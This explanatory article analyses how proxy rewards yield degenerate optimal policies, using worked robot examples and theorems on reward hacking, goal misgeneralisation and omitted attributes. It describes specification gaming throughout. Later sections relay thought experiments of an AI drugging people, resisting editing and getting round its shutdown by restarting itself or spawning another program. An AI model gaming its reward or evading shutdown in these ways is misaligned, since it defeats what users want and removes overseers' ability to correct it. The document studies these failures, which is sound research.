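# How Proxy Reward Functions Can Yield Degenerate Optimal Policies in Large State Spaces

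## Rewards, proxies and optimal policies, with a small example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score, called the reward. Engineers have used it to train programs that beat the best human players at Go and poker, to control the plasma in fusion reactors, and to adjust the behaviour of large language models. The designer chooses the reward and training determines the actions, so the agent can find solutions the designer never thought of.

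The reward a designer writes down is seldom exactly what the designer wants. It is a proxy that agrees with the real aim in most of the cases the designer had in mind. The behaviour that scores highest on a proxy can still be something nobody intended, such as repeating one small rewarded act forever. When an agent exploits a gap between the proxy and the real aim, researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming. This can happen even when the proxy heavily punishes every disaster the designer foresaw, and it becomes easier as the agent gains access to more situations.

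### The formal setting

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) and a reward function r(s, a). The set S, called the state space, contains every situation the environment can be in, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include any information about the past that still matters. At each time step, the agent observes the state, acts, receives a reward and moves to the next state. The agent follows a policy π, which gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s.

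A policy produces a stream of rewards, and comparing policies requires turning each stream into a single number. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, set out the usual ways of doing so. The commonest is the expected discounted return,

J(π; r) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where E denotes the average over all the chance involved and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The alternative is the average reward: the expected sum of the first H rewards, divided by H, as H grows without limit. This treats the distant future as no less important than the present.

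An optimal policy has an expected return at least as high as that of any other policy from every starting state. Which policies are optimal depends on the environment, the reward function and how rewards are added up over time. Here the environment is fixed and the reward function varies. The true reward r scores states and actions exactly as the designer would, while the proxy reward r̂ is the one the agent receives. An agent that fully optimises its reward follows a policy π that maximises J(π; r̂), its expected return under the proxy, but the designer cares about J(π; r), its expected return under the true reward. An optimal policy for the proxy is degenerate if it is extreme, repetitive or worthless by the true reward.

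### A warehouse robot

As an illustration, take an invented robot whose designer wants ten parcels put on shelves. The proxy pays +1 each time the robot puts a parcel on a shelf, −1,000 each time it collides with something, and 0 otherwise. The robot starts at the shelves with the first parcel already in its gripper. Shelving a parcel takes one step and fetching the next takes another, so the robot can shelve a parcel at times 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18, after which nothing remains to be earned. With γ = 0.99 its return is

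1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … + 0.99¹⁸ = (1 − 0.99²⁰) / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 9.15.

The robot cannot work faster than this and there are only ten rewards to collect, so no policy can do better, and the optimal policy completes the task.

Now suppose the engineers add an action for taking a parcel down from a shelf, which also takes one step. The addition is sensible, because staff sometimes want a parcel back. But the robot can now shelve the first parcel, take it down, shelve it again, and carry on for ever:

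1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.25.

That is five and a half times the return for finishing the job, and nine parcels stay on the floor. To measure the loss, let the true reward r equal the proxy, except that r counts only the first time each parcel reaches a shelf.

| Policy | Return under proxy r̂ | Return under true reward r | Long-run average of r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelve all ten, then stop | 9.15 | 9.15 | 0 |
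| Shelve all ten, then re-shelve the last one for ever | 50.25 | 9.15 | 0.5 |
| Re-shelve the first one for ever | 50.25 | 1 | 0.5 |

The collision penalty works, in that none of these policies involves a crash. From any moment onwards, all the shelving the robot could ever do is worth at most 50.25, which is too little to offset a certain collision. A designer who checked whether the proxy could ever make a crash worthwhile would have found nothing wrong.

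The proxy did not change either. Every sequence of events that the old robot could produce still gets the same score. However, the engineers' addition lets the robot reach a state that the old robot could not, in which a parcel that has been on a shelf is back in the gripper. The proxy was already wrong about that state, since it gives credit for a second shelving and the true reward does not, but the error was harmless as long as no policy could get there. Enlarging the set of possible moves changed which policy is optimal.

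The table also shows a tie. A robot that shelves everything and then loops earns exactly as much proxy reward as one that never gets past the first parcel, because the proxy counts shelvings, not parcels. A very small collision risk can break the tie. If each trip across the floor carries a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, then each trip lowers expected reward by 0.001, and the nine trips needed to fetch the other parcels lower it by about 0.008 after discounting. Staying at the shelf with the first parcel is then strictly better, so the collision penalty favours the useless policy even though the penalty works exactly as the designer intended.

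A degenerate policy can be useless without being disastrous. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes judging an agent against a baseline value, the true value of what would have happened if no agent had been deployed. With no robot the warehouse scores 0, so the looping robot, at 1, is slightly better than no robot. Even an agent that falls below the baseline need not be catastrophic, and the paper gives the example of a robot that knocks over a vase. Degenerate policies range from wasteful to very harmful, and we can't tell how harmful a policy is just from knowing that it is degenerate.

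The warehouse example resembles an older one in the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, where Russell and Norvig (1995) warned that an agent judged by the amount of dirt it cleans up will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly remove it. In the later version, in the chapter *Intelligent Agents*, the agent dumps the dirt it has collected back onto the floor. According to that chapter, what is rational for an agent depends on the performance measure, the agent's prior knowledge, what it has perceived so far, and the actions it can perform. The engineers in the warehouse example changed only the available actions.

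A similar change of options matters in a small experiment with a trained agent. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a bin. The proxy counts the cells that a cheap sensor does not register as dirty, and the true reward counts the units of dirt that reach the bin. The robot can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, one unit at a time, or cover it with a rug. Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that only covered dirt averaged 24.0 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward, and the one that delivered dirt averaged 23.9 and 3.6, so the proxy hardly distinguishes them. Osei then trained a neural network on the proxy, with some extra guidance to help it find the dirt. It finished with a proxy score of 23 and had delivered no dirt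 to the bin.

Without the rug, the same proxy would be nearly adequate, because a robot that can carry only one unit at a time would have to take at least three of the four to the bin before the sensor registered a clean floor. Osei trained on a single fixed layout, so the experiment is evidence that this failure can happen but provides little information about how often it does.

More precise control over existing actions can have a similar effect. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes a traffic simulation in which the researchers let the agent choose its actions on a finer scale. The proxy reward stayed roughly constant, but the true reward fell. As with the rug, the extra freedom did damage by opening up worse ways to get about the same proxy score.

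*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour in AI systems. It draws the general lesson that a reward function cannot be assessed on its own, because rewards and environmental constraints jointly specify a task. For example, rewarding an agent for collecting items along a path is a reasonable way to encourage it to follow the path, but if the items reappear, the agent can keep getting reward by collecting the same ones.

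### Why designers use proxies at all

The warehouse robot's behaviour is easy to fix by rewarding it only the first time each parcel goes on a shelf. Russell and Norvig's textbook offers similar advice, which is that designers should reward what they want. The advice is good but limited, because even the corrected rule only roughly captures what a warehouse owner cares about. It leaves out heavy parcels stacked on fragile ones, blocked fire exits, wear on the motors and whether anybody can find a parcel afterwards. The "true reward" in the example is true only by stipulation.

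Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, start from the premise that human preferences are too complex to write down exactly, so in practice an agent always optimises some r̂. They assume that a person with enough time could in principle write out their preferences as a computer program, but that a person who has had almost no time is uncertain which program it would be. They call this specification uncertainty and distinguish it from ignorance of how the environment works. A designer can therefore understand the warehouse perfectly and still give the robot the wrong reward. The assumption that a person could write such a program is generous, since it requires them to have settled preferences.

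Learning the reward from people does not remove the difficulty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, people choose between pairs of outputs. Engineers fit a neural network to predict these choices, then use the network as the reward function. Marklund and colleagues count this reward function as a proxy too, because a finite set of choices gives only limited information about what people want.

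Designers also use proxies because they are easier to measure. The owner of the dirty floor wants to know how clean it is, but as Russell and Norvig observed, weighing the dirt collected is easier. The training process must compute a reward at every step, perhaps millions of times, which is practical with a cheap sensor but not with careful human inspection.

Sometimes the true aim is easy to measure but unsuitable for training. In the computer game NetHack, the goal is to retrieve an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. A program can easily detect success, but success is so rare that an agent rewarded only for it would have nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's running score, which also rises when the player kills monsters or collects gold. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition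 stayed in the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly instead of making progress. They treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes the target.

A proxy can also omit part of the true reward without doing harm. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) imagine a robot that can clean any selection of three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen never reverses the true order of two cleaning plans, though it scores some unequal plans the same. A proxy that rewards only the attic can reverse the order, because it scores cleaning just the attic as 1 and cleaning the other two rooms as 0, when their true values are 1 and 2. Cleaning all three rooms is still among the optimal policies under this proxy, because cleaning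 the other rooms doesn't lower the robot's reward. A proxy can therefore misjudge many pairs of policies and still have an acceptable policy among its optimal ones.

### A flawed optimum and a flawed learning process

The looping robot's policy is optimal under the reward it received, so longer training or a larger network would only make it reach the loop more reliably. Because the optimal policy is itself the problem, the fix is to change the reward or the set of possible actions.

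An agent can also go wrong when the optimal policy is the one the designers want. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a game in which the agent receives a reward if and only if it collects a coin, which is exactly what the designers want. During training, reaching the end of the level was closely correlated with getting the coin, and the agent learned to go to the end of the level. When reaching the end no longer meant getting the coin, the agent still went to the end. This is called goal misgeneralisation, as opposed to goal misspecification, where the reward itself is at fault. The fault here was in the learning, and more varied training levels could correct it without changing the reward. A system can have both faults, and they may look alike from the outside.

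Imperfect learning can hide a flaw in the proxy's optimal policy. A warehouse robot that never tries taking a parcel down and putting it back will shelve all ten parcels and stop, and its designer may well credit the reward function. Skalse and colleagues point out that the behaviour in many recorded cases of reward hacking is not optimal under the proxy, because reinforcement learning often settles on suboptimal policies. They therefore call a proxy and a true reward hackable if moving from some policy to another, whether or not either is optimal, raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Whether a trained system gets close to the proxy's optimum is a separate, empirical question. Skalse and colleagues add that better optimisation often brings sudden, qualitative changes in behaviour, so a robot that shelved parcels properly throughout its trials may start repeatedly removing and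 reshelving them after further training.

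## Why the best policy for a reward is usually an extreme one

It is normal for an optimal policy to do only one thing, like the warehouse robot that re-shelves one parcel forever. This follows from how expected return depends on behaviour, and it happens under good rewards as well as bad ones. The argument is easiest to follow if we describe a policy by how often it does each thing, rather than by its rule for choosing actions.

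### Counting what a policy does

The occupancy measure of a policy π gives one number for each combination of a state s and an action a:

η(s, a) = P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …

A policy's occupancy measure gives the expected number of times the agent takes each action a in each state s, with later occasions discounted by a factor of γ per step. These numbers add up to 1/(1 − γ) for any policy, or 100 when γ = 0.99, so an agent can do more of one thing only by doing less of another.

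The re-shelving robot takes three kinds of step. Shelving the parcel for the first time has a discounted count of 1, later re-shelvings have a count of about 49.25, and taking the parcel down has a count of about 49.75. The proxy rewards for these steps are 1, 1 and 0, and the true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Multiplying each count by its reward and adding the results gives a return of 50.25 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, the same as before.

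The same calculation works for every policy and every reward:

J(π; r) = the sum, over all s and a, of η(s, a) × r(s, a).

Expected return is therefore linear in the occupancy measure. If one policy's occupancy measure is halfway between those of two other policies, its return is halfway between theirs.

Policies exist at such halfway points. An agent could toss a coin at the start and then follow one of two policies throughout. An ordinary policy, which looks only at the current state, can match the resulting occupancy measure η by taking action a in state s with probability η(s, a) divided by the total of η over all actions in s. Tossing a coin once at the start is different from averaging the two policies' action probabilities. In a hallway example from Skalse and colleagues, an agent that tosses a coin between "always go left" and "always go right" picks a direction and sticks to it,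 whereas an agent that averages the action probabilities chooses a direction afresh at every step.

### Why a maximum lies at a corner

The entries of an occupancy measure cannot be negative, and the total for each state must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow into it from the preceding states. These conditions are linear, so the achievable occupancy measures form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and a finite number of corners, like a polygon but usually in many more dimensions.

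The corners belong to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) prove in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that every achievable occupancy measure is a mixture of the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. They start with a policy that sometimes randomises and pick a deterministic policy that uses only actions the first one sometimes takes. They then subtract the largest multiple of the deterministic policy's occupancy measure that leaves no entry negative. At least one entry falls to zero, so what remains, once rescaled, belongs to a policy with fewer random choices. Repeating this step eventually removes all the randomness.

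Because return is linear, the return of a mixture is a weighted average of the returns of the deterministic policies in it, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. Every reward function therefore has an optimal policy that is deterministic. A mixture can also be optimal, but only when all the policies in it tie for the highest return, as they did in the warehouse before the small collision risk broke the tie.

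An extreme policy can be harmless. The policy that shelves ten parcels and stops was also deterministic, and there is always a corner that is optimal for the true reward. A deterministic policy can also alternate between tasks if the state records what it did last. The difficulty is that maximising a proxy means going all the way to some corner, however unsure the designer is that it is the right one, because nothing in the calculation favours a more cautious policy in the middle.

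There are also very many corners. With |A| actions available in each of |S| states, there are |A| to the power |S| deterministic policies. With two actions, three states give 8 policies, ten states give 1,024, and 100 states give about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Some of these policies share a corner because they differ only in states they never reach, but the number of corners still grows exponentially in most environments of interest. A designer could not inspect 10³⁰ policies by hand, but standard algorithms can find the best one without listing them all, so optimising over the set is much easier than checking it.

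### A small change in the proxy and a large change in the policy

Suppose a robot can shelve parcels and sweep the floor. It has three deterministic policies. One only sweeps and scores (0, 10), meaning 0 for shelving and 10 for sweeping. One only shelves and scores (10, 0). The third sweeps on its way between the shelves, which saves time, and scores (7, 7). The designer values the two tasks equally, so the true reward is the sum of the two scores. The proxy multiplies the sweeping score by a weight w before adding.

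| Weight w | Proxy return of (0, 10) | Proxy return of (7, 7) | Proxy return of (10, 0) | True return of the proxy's best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14 | 10 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10.5 | 10 | 14 |
| 0.43 | 4.3 | 10.01 | 10 | 14 |
| 0.42 | 4.2 | 9.94 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 10 |

The balanced policy beats pure shelving when 7 + 7w exceeds 10, or when w is above 3/7 (about 0.429). It beats pure sweeping when w is below 7/3. A designer can therefore give sweeping half its true weight without reducing the true return. But when w falls from 0.43 to 0.42, the optimal robot stops sweeping, and the true return drops from 14 to 10. The best available proxy return only falls from 10.01 to 10, so a designer watching it would have no warning of the drop.

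The drop is sudden, but the proxy's total error limits its size. At w = 0.42 the proxy undervalues the balanced policy by 0.58 × 7 = 4.06, and the designer loses 4. In general, the loss is at most the amount by which the proxy undervalues the truly best policy plus the amount by which it overvalues the chosen one. A tiny change in w can cause a loss this large only because w was already far from 1.

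Adding another corner can make the change more gradual. Suppose the robot also has a policy that scores (9, 4), with a true return of 13. That policy is optimal under the proxy for w between 1/4 and 2/3, so at w = 0.42 the designer loses 1 instead of 4. But at w = 0.5 the designer loses 1 instead of 0. An extra policy can therefore reduce or increase the loss, depending on its scores and how wrong the proxy is.

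*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses these jumps in general. If rewards change by at most ε, optimal values change by at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, for example, changing rewards by up to 0.001 changes optimal values by at most 0.1. But the optimal policy can change abruptly, because where two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make either one strictly better.

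In the proof, Xu raises the value of one tied action by ε, then solves for the reward function that would produce the new values. This function differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε. Randomising among the tied actions doesn't remove the jump. If a policy chooses equally among m tied actions, the change moves (m − 1)/m of the probability, which is at least half, to the action with the raised value, however small ε is.

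The optimal policy is stable under small changes to the rewards when no actions are tied for best. If the best action in every state has a value at least δ higher than the next best, Xu's bound implies that changing the rewards by less than δ(1 − γ)/2 does not change the optimal policy. For δ = 1 and γ = 0.99 that margin is 0.005, so even small reward errors may change the optimal policy of an agent that gives heavy weight to distant rewards.

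Xu applies the analysis to language models, treating the text so far as the state and the next word or word fragment as the action. Many continuations are about equally good, so ties or near-ties should be common. A reward for correct final answers gives the same score whether the answer came from sound reasoning or from a guess with an invented justification, and whether it is short or long. A small bonus for the right format or a small penalty for length can then switch the optimal behaviour abruptly. This could plausibly explain some sudden changes in trained models, but the theorems concern exact optima, which training may not reach. Xu also proves that adding a bonus for randomness to the reward, known as entropy regularisation, makes the policy change smoothly again, though the policy becomes more random and gives up some of the original reward.

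### Proxies on which every improvement is harmless

A designer might not need the proxy's optimum to be ideal. It could be enough that raising the proxy return never lowers the true return, so that training can stop anywhere without having done damage. Such a pair of rewards is the opposite of a hackable one, and Skalse and colleagues call it unhackable over a set of policies if the set contains no π and π′ for which

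J(π′; r̂) > J(π; r̂) and J(π′; r) < J(π; r).

Two rewards can be unhackable in two uninteresting ways. One of them may be trivial, meaning that every policy in the set gets the same return, or the two may be equivalent, meaning that they rank all the policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that these are the only ways if the set of policies contains an open set. Roughly, this means that the set includes some randomising policy together with every slight adjustment of that policy's action probabilities. The theorem requires finitely many states and actions but makes no special assumptions about how the environment works.

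From a point inside the polytope, an agent can move a little in any direction. Because returns are linear, the moves that leave the true return unchanged form a flat surface through that point, and so do the moves that leave the proxy return unchanged. If the two surfaces differ, moves into a wedge between them raise the proxy return and lower the true return. If they coincide, either both returns rise on the same side of the surface, or every move that raises the proxy return lowers the true return, which makes the proxy hackable. Linearity also means that two returns that agree near one point agree everywhere.

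In the shelving and sweeping example, w = 0.9 is close to correct and leads to the right optimum, but the proxy and true rewards are still a hackable pair. Mixing the three policies in suitable proportions can produce scores of (6, 6) or (7, 4.95), and moving from the first to the second raises the proxy return from 11.4 to 11.455 while lowering the true return from 12 to 11.95. The same happens with the cleaning robot whose proxy leaves out the kitchen, once it can randomise. Switching from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning only the attic with probability one half raises the proxy return from 0 to 0.5 and lowers the true return from 1 to 0.5.

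The problem remains even if we consider only good policies. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies to the set of all policies whose return is within a fixed distance of the optimum, however small, and to the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

If the robot must instead choose one of the three original policies without mixing them, every w from 3/7 to 7/3 gives an unhackable pair. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over any finite set of policies, every reward forms an unhackable pair with some non-trivial, non-equivalent reward. They gradually turn the original reward into its opposite and stop as soon as two policies that had different returns become tied. The new reward then no longer distinguishes those two policies, but it has not reversed the order of any two policies.

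*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the statement of this second theorem by adding a condition that the original proof used without stating. The occupancy measures of the policies must not all lie on one line. A set of two policies shows why the condition matters. Their occupancy measures always lie on one line, so a second reward can only rank the policies the same way, tie them or reverse them, and none of these gives the partner the theorem guarantees. The researchers describe the correction as minor. They also prove the first theorem by a different method, which extends it to agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment. The guarantee for finite sets does not extend to these agents.

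The finite result covers the set of all deterministic policies, which always includes an optimal one. Its practical relevance is limited, though, because many training methods adjust action probabilities gradually and pass through randomising policies on the way. An unhackable pair also does not ensure a good optimum. At exactly w = 3/7, pure shelving ties for best under the proxy, although its true return is 10, not 14.

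The first theorem relies on a definition that Skalse and colleagues call "arguably too strict". It treats a reversal of 0.05 the same as a catastrophe, and it counts reversals between policies that training would never visit. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts cases in which some complicated behaviour has a low proxy return and a high true return, although, as they point out, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way. They suggest ignoring reversals below some threshold, or weighting them by how likely training is to encounter them. The theorem shows that improving an imperfect proxy is not guaranteed to be harmless, but it does not show that optimising one will usually cause much harm.

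### How the true return can rise and then fall

Karwowski and colleagues use the polytope to study what happens as a policy approaches the optimum. They treat each reward function as an arrow pointing in the direction of increasing return, and measure how wrong a proxy is by the angle between its arrow and the true reward's arrow. Before measuring, they discard the parts of each arrow that don't affect how policies compare, so an angle of zero means the two rewards rank all policies identically.

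Suppose training starts inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. At first it moves straight along the proxy's arrow, which also raises the true return if the angle between the proxy and true rewards' arrows is less than 90 degrees. Eventually it reaches a face of the polytope and has to turn and continue along that face. The new direction still raises the proxy return, but it may lower the true return.

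The shelving and sweeping robot shows both stages if we treat its two scores as the space in which training moves. Suppose it starts with an equal mixture of the three original policies, which scores about (5.67, 5.67), and w = 0.42. Training first follows the proxy's arrow to about (7.28, 6.34), on the edge between the balanced policy and pure shelving, which raises the true return from 11.3 to 13.6. It then moves along the edge to pure shelving at (10, 0), which adds only 0.05 to the proxy return and lowers the true return by 3.6. With w = 0.43, training reaches almost the same point on the edge but then moves towards the balanced policy, and the true return keeps rising to 14.

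In two dimensions, the true return falls along an edge exactly when the perpendicular to that edge lies between the arrows for the proxy and true rewards. Karwowski and colleagues show that, in any number of dimensions, the true return can fall along a face only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to that face. A fall is therefore possible in fewer cases when the angle between the rewards is small. They also prove that each new stretch of the path gains less proxy return per unit of distance than the last. The angle between the proxy and the perpendicular therefore shrinks as training continues, which makes a fall more likely.

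To find out how often such falls happen, they solved a large number of small artificial environments:

- square grids with sides of 2 to 14 cells
- grids with a cliff along one edge, with sides of 2 to 9 cells and a 50% chance of slipping near the drop
- environments with random transitions, 2 to 512 states and 2 to 4 actions
- branching trees 2 to 9 levels deep

They drew pairs of reward functions at random, set some of the values to zero, and blended each pair in different proportions to get proxies at various distances from the true reward. They varied γ from 0.5 to 0.99 and controlled the optimisation pressure by changing how strongly the method favoured random behaviour. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points.

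That figure leaves out runs in which the true return climbs to a mediocre level and stays there, and it counts falls of any size, most of which were small. In follow-up runs on random environments, the average fall, counting runs with no fall, ranged from under 1% to about 3% of the gap between the worst and best possible true returns, depending on which feature of the environments the researchers varied. The angle between the rewards had the clearest effect, and larger angles went with larger falls (a correlation of 0.29). Agents with a higher γ also did slightly worse. The same geometry gives a rule for stopping training before any fall can begin, but stopping then gives up some reward.

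Commenters on the team's forum post, also titled *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, objected that random reward functions are a poor model of real proxies, since two random arrows in a space with many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Blending rewards partly addresses this because it also produces smaller angles. Another objection was that the angle gives equal weight to every state and action. Two rewards can agree in all the situations that people normally see and still be far apart by this measure, and one of the researchers agreed that it will often not match how close two rewards seem. A further objection was that language model training is probably very unlike a direct climb through the polytope, which limits how far the 19.3% figure applies to such systems.

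The number of states had no significant effect on the size of the fall, even when Karwowski and colleagues repeated the test with larger environments. So the exponential growth in the number of corners is not enough by itself to make a randomly chosen proxy worse. In the warehouse, the proxy failed because one particular addition let the robot reach a state that the proxy scored wrongly. A designed proxy contains only the errors its designer didn't think of, unlike a random reward, which contains errors of all kinds everywhere.

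## Rewards that rule out known disasters but leave other things out

A designer who finds the warehouse robot re-shelving one parcel forever will probably add a penalty for that behaviour. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 each time the robot takes a parcel down from a shelf. The old loop is now far worse than doing nothing. But the robot might be able to balance a parcel on the edge of the shelf, collect its point, and tip the parcel back into its gripper without the sensors registering that it took anything down. If so, it can run this new loop as fast as the old one, and its return is again 50.25 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward.

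A patch can also succeed without removing every loop. Suppose the robot cannot balance parcels and can repeat a shelving only by knocking the parcel onto the floor, picking it up and shelving it again. This loop takes three steps per point, while fetching and shelving a fresh parcel takes two. Looping from the start gives a proxy return of 33.7, but shelving all ten parcels first and then looping gives 36.4. The optimal robot therefore finishes the job before it starts looping, and the true return is 9.15.

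A penalty lowers the proxy return of only the policies it covers, so if it is large enough, the new optimum is the highest-scoring policy it doesn't cover. The penalty works if some acceptable policy outscores every unacceptable policy it misses. A designer who has seen only the original bad optimum knows little about which policy ranks next.

### Early statements of the problem

Stuart Russell, the textbook's co-author, described the general danger in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), his contribution to a discussion on Edge.org. He wrote that a system optimising a function of n variables, when the objective depends on only k of them, will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. The result may be very bad if people care about one of those variables. Russell compared this to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what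 you want".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, used the term "nearest unblocked strategy" for the version of this problem that arises when programmers patch one bad behaviour at a time. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates it with an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first the AI organises files and tells jokes. With more computing power it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 points for any event in which the AI administers heroin. It then considers cocaine, and after that designing a drug that is not on the prohibited list. When the programmers penalise all forcible drugging by the AI, it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. After one more penalty it goes back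 to helping landladies take out the garbage, and the problem seems solved. Later, when it is capable enough to resist further editing, it finds the option of altering human brains to produce their own opiates.

In each round, the proxy r̂ᵢ has an optimal policy that the programmers dislike, so they subtract a penalty to get a new proxy r̂ᵢ₊₁. The new optimum is acceptable among the policies available at the time. When more policies become available, the optimum moves to one that differs from the disliked policy only enough to avoid the penalty. Whatever made heroin score well, such as a strong effect on the brain's pleasure system, is also true of cocaine, and the penalty did not address that feature. A patch can therefore pass every test at one level of ability and fail at the next.

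Arbital limits the argument to agents that search for whatever best meets a criterion, in domains with too many possibilities to list, where nobody can specify exactly what counts as success. It does not apply to noughts and crosses, where a designer who wants to keep an agent out of the centre square can check all nine squares and confirm that no other square plays the same role. Chess has far too many positions to check, but its rules define a win exactly, so a chess program does not need endless patches.

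Arbital's *Patch resistance* describes a second way for patches to fail. Some behaviours help with almost any goal, so penalising one form of such a behaviour leaves a strong incentive for its other forms. An AI that loses a million points for deleting its shutdown function can write another function that restarts it after each shutdown. If the programmers then penalise running after a shutdown, it can build a separate program to carry on its work.

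These are thought experiments, and the same literature contains little evidence from real systems. A reader commenting on the forum post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* cited Eurisko, an early AI program by Douglas Lenat that devised strategies for a naval wargame. Several times, the organisers changed the rules and Eurisko found strategies close to the ones they had ruled out.

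The post asks whether an AI could learn the purpose behind a series of patches. In its example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, the designer forbids breaking white vases, and the robot then breaks a blue one and a red one. A system that generalised from the first few prohibitions would avoid breaking any vases. The post asks whether prohibitions on breaking vases, vacuuming the cat and bleaching paintings could teach a system not to imprison children. One commenter argued that neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits their data, and that "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that this helps only when the intended rule is the simpler one. If people give rewards by pressing a button, the simplest hypothesis may be that the goal is to get the button pressed.

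A commenter on the first Arbital entry doubted that anyone would build a system to maximise an explicit goal minus a list of bad methods, because the design looks obviously hopeless. Yudkowsky replied that advanced systems would probably end up maximising something over a rich set of options, whatever their designers called it. They disagreed about which systems people will build, but both accepted that patching a maximiser is a poor plan.

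### A model of what happens to omitted attributes

Patching a proxy to rule out a known disaster makes it cover one more thing, but it still omits everything else it left out before. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model how optimisation affects the things a proxy omits.

In their model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), each measuring one attribute that the designer cares about. The true reward r(s) increases whenever one attribute increases and the others stay the same. The model represents limited resources by a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also increases with every attribute. Each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ. A state is feasible if it satisfies the constraint and all the lower bounds.

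The designer gives the robot a proxy r̂ that depends on only J of the L attributes, with J < L, and increases with each of them. All of these functions are continuous. The robot starts from some initial state and changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states, until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value. The model assumes nothing else about the route. It has no discounting or explicit policies, because the rewards are defined on states of the world and the robot moves the world towards the best-scoring state.

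Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1, if a robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound in that state. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its lower bound. The robot could reduce it slightly without affecting the proxy, and this would free some resources because C increases with every attribute. The robot could use those resources to slightly increase an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the robot would not have settled on that state.

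The proof assumes that attributes compete for resources, so that reducing an omitted attribute frees something the robot can use elsewhere. The three-room cleaning robot of Skalse and colleagues faced no such competition, so it could clean the other rooms even when the proxy rewarded only the attic. If its battery could run down, time spent on the kitchen would leave less for the attic, and the theorem would apply. The proof also fails if an included attribute needs an omitted one. A video site can't earn advertising revenue from users who have left in disgust, so it has some reason to keep them content even if its proxy counts only revenue. The theorem's conditions therefore define when the problem occurs more precisely than Russell did when he said it "often" does.

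Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true reward is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard, so the proxy contains only revenue and quality.

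Let every lower bound be zero. The true reward is highest when all four attributes equal 5, which uses exactly 4 × 25 = 100 units of resource and gives a total of 20. The proxy is highest when revenue and quality both equal √50, or about 7.07, and diversity and well-being are zero, for a total of about 14.1. Suppose the system starts with a simple chronological feed that scores 1 on each of the first two attributes and 7 on each of the others, and that it changes each pair in step:

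| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 2.78 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system gives up a little diversity and well-being for large gains in revenue and quality, and everyone benefits. The trade-off then gets steadily worse. When revenue is at 7 and diversity is at 1, a small gain in revenue lowers diversity by about seven times as much. Over the last step in the table, the proxy rises by 0.14 while the true reward falls by 1.86. A designer who watched only the proxy would see continued but slowing progress.

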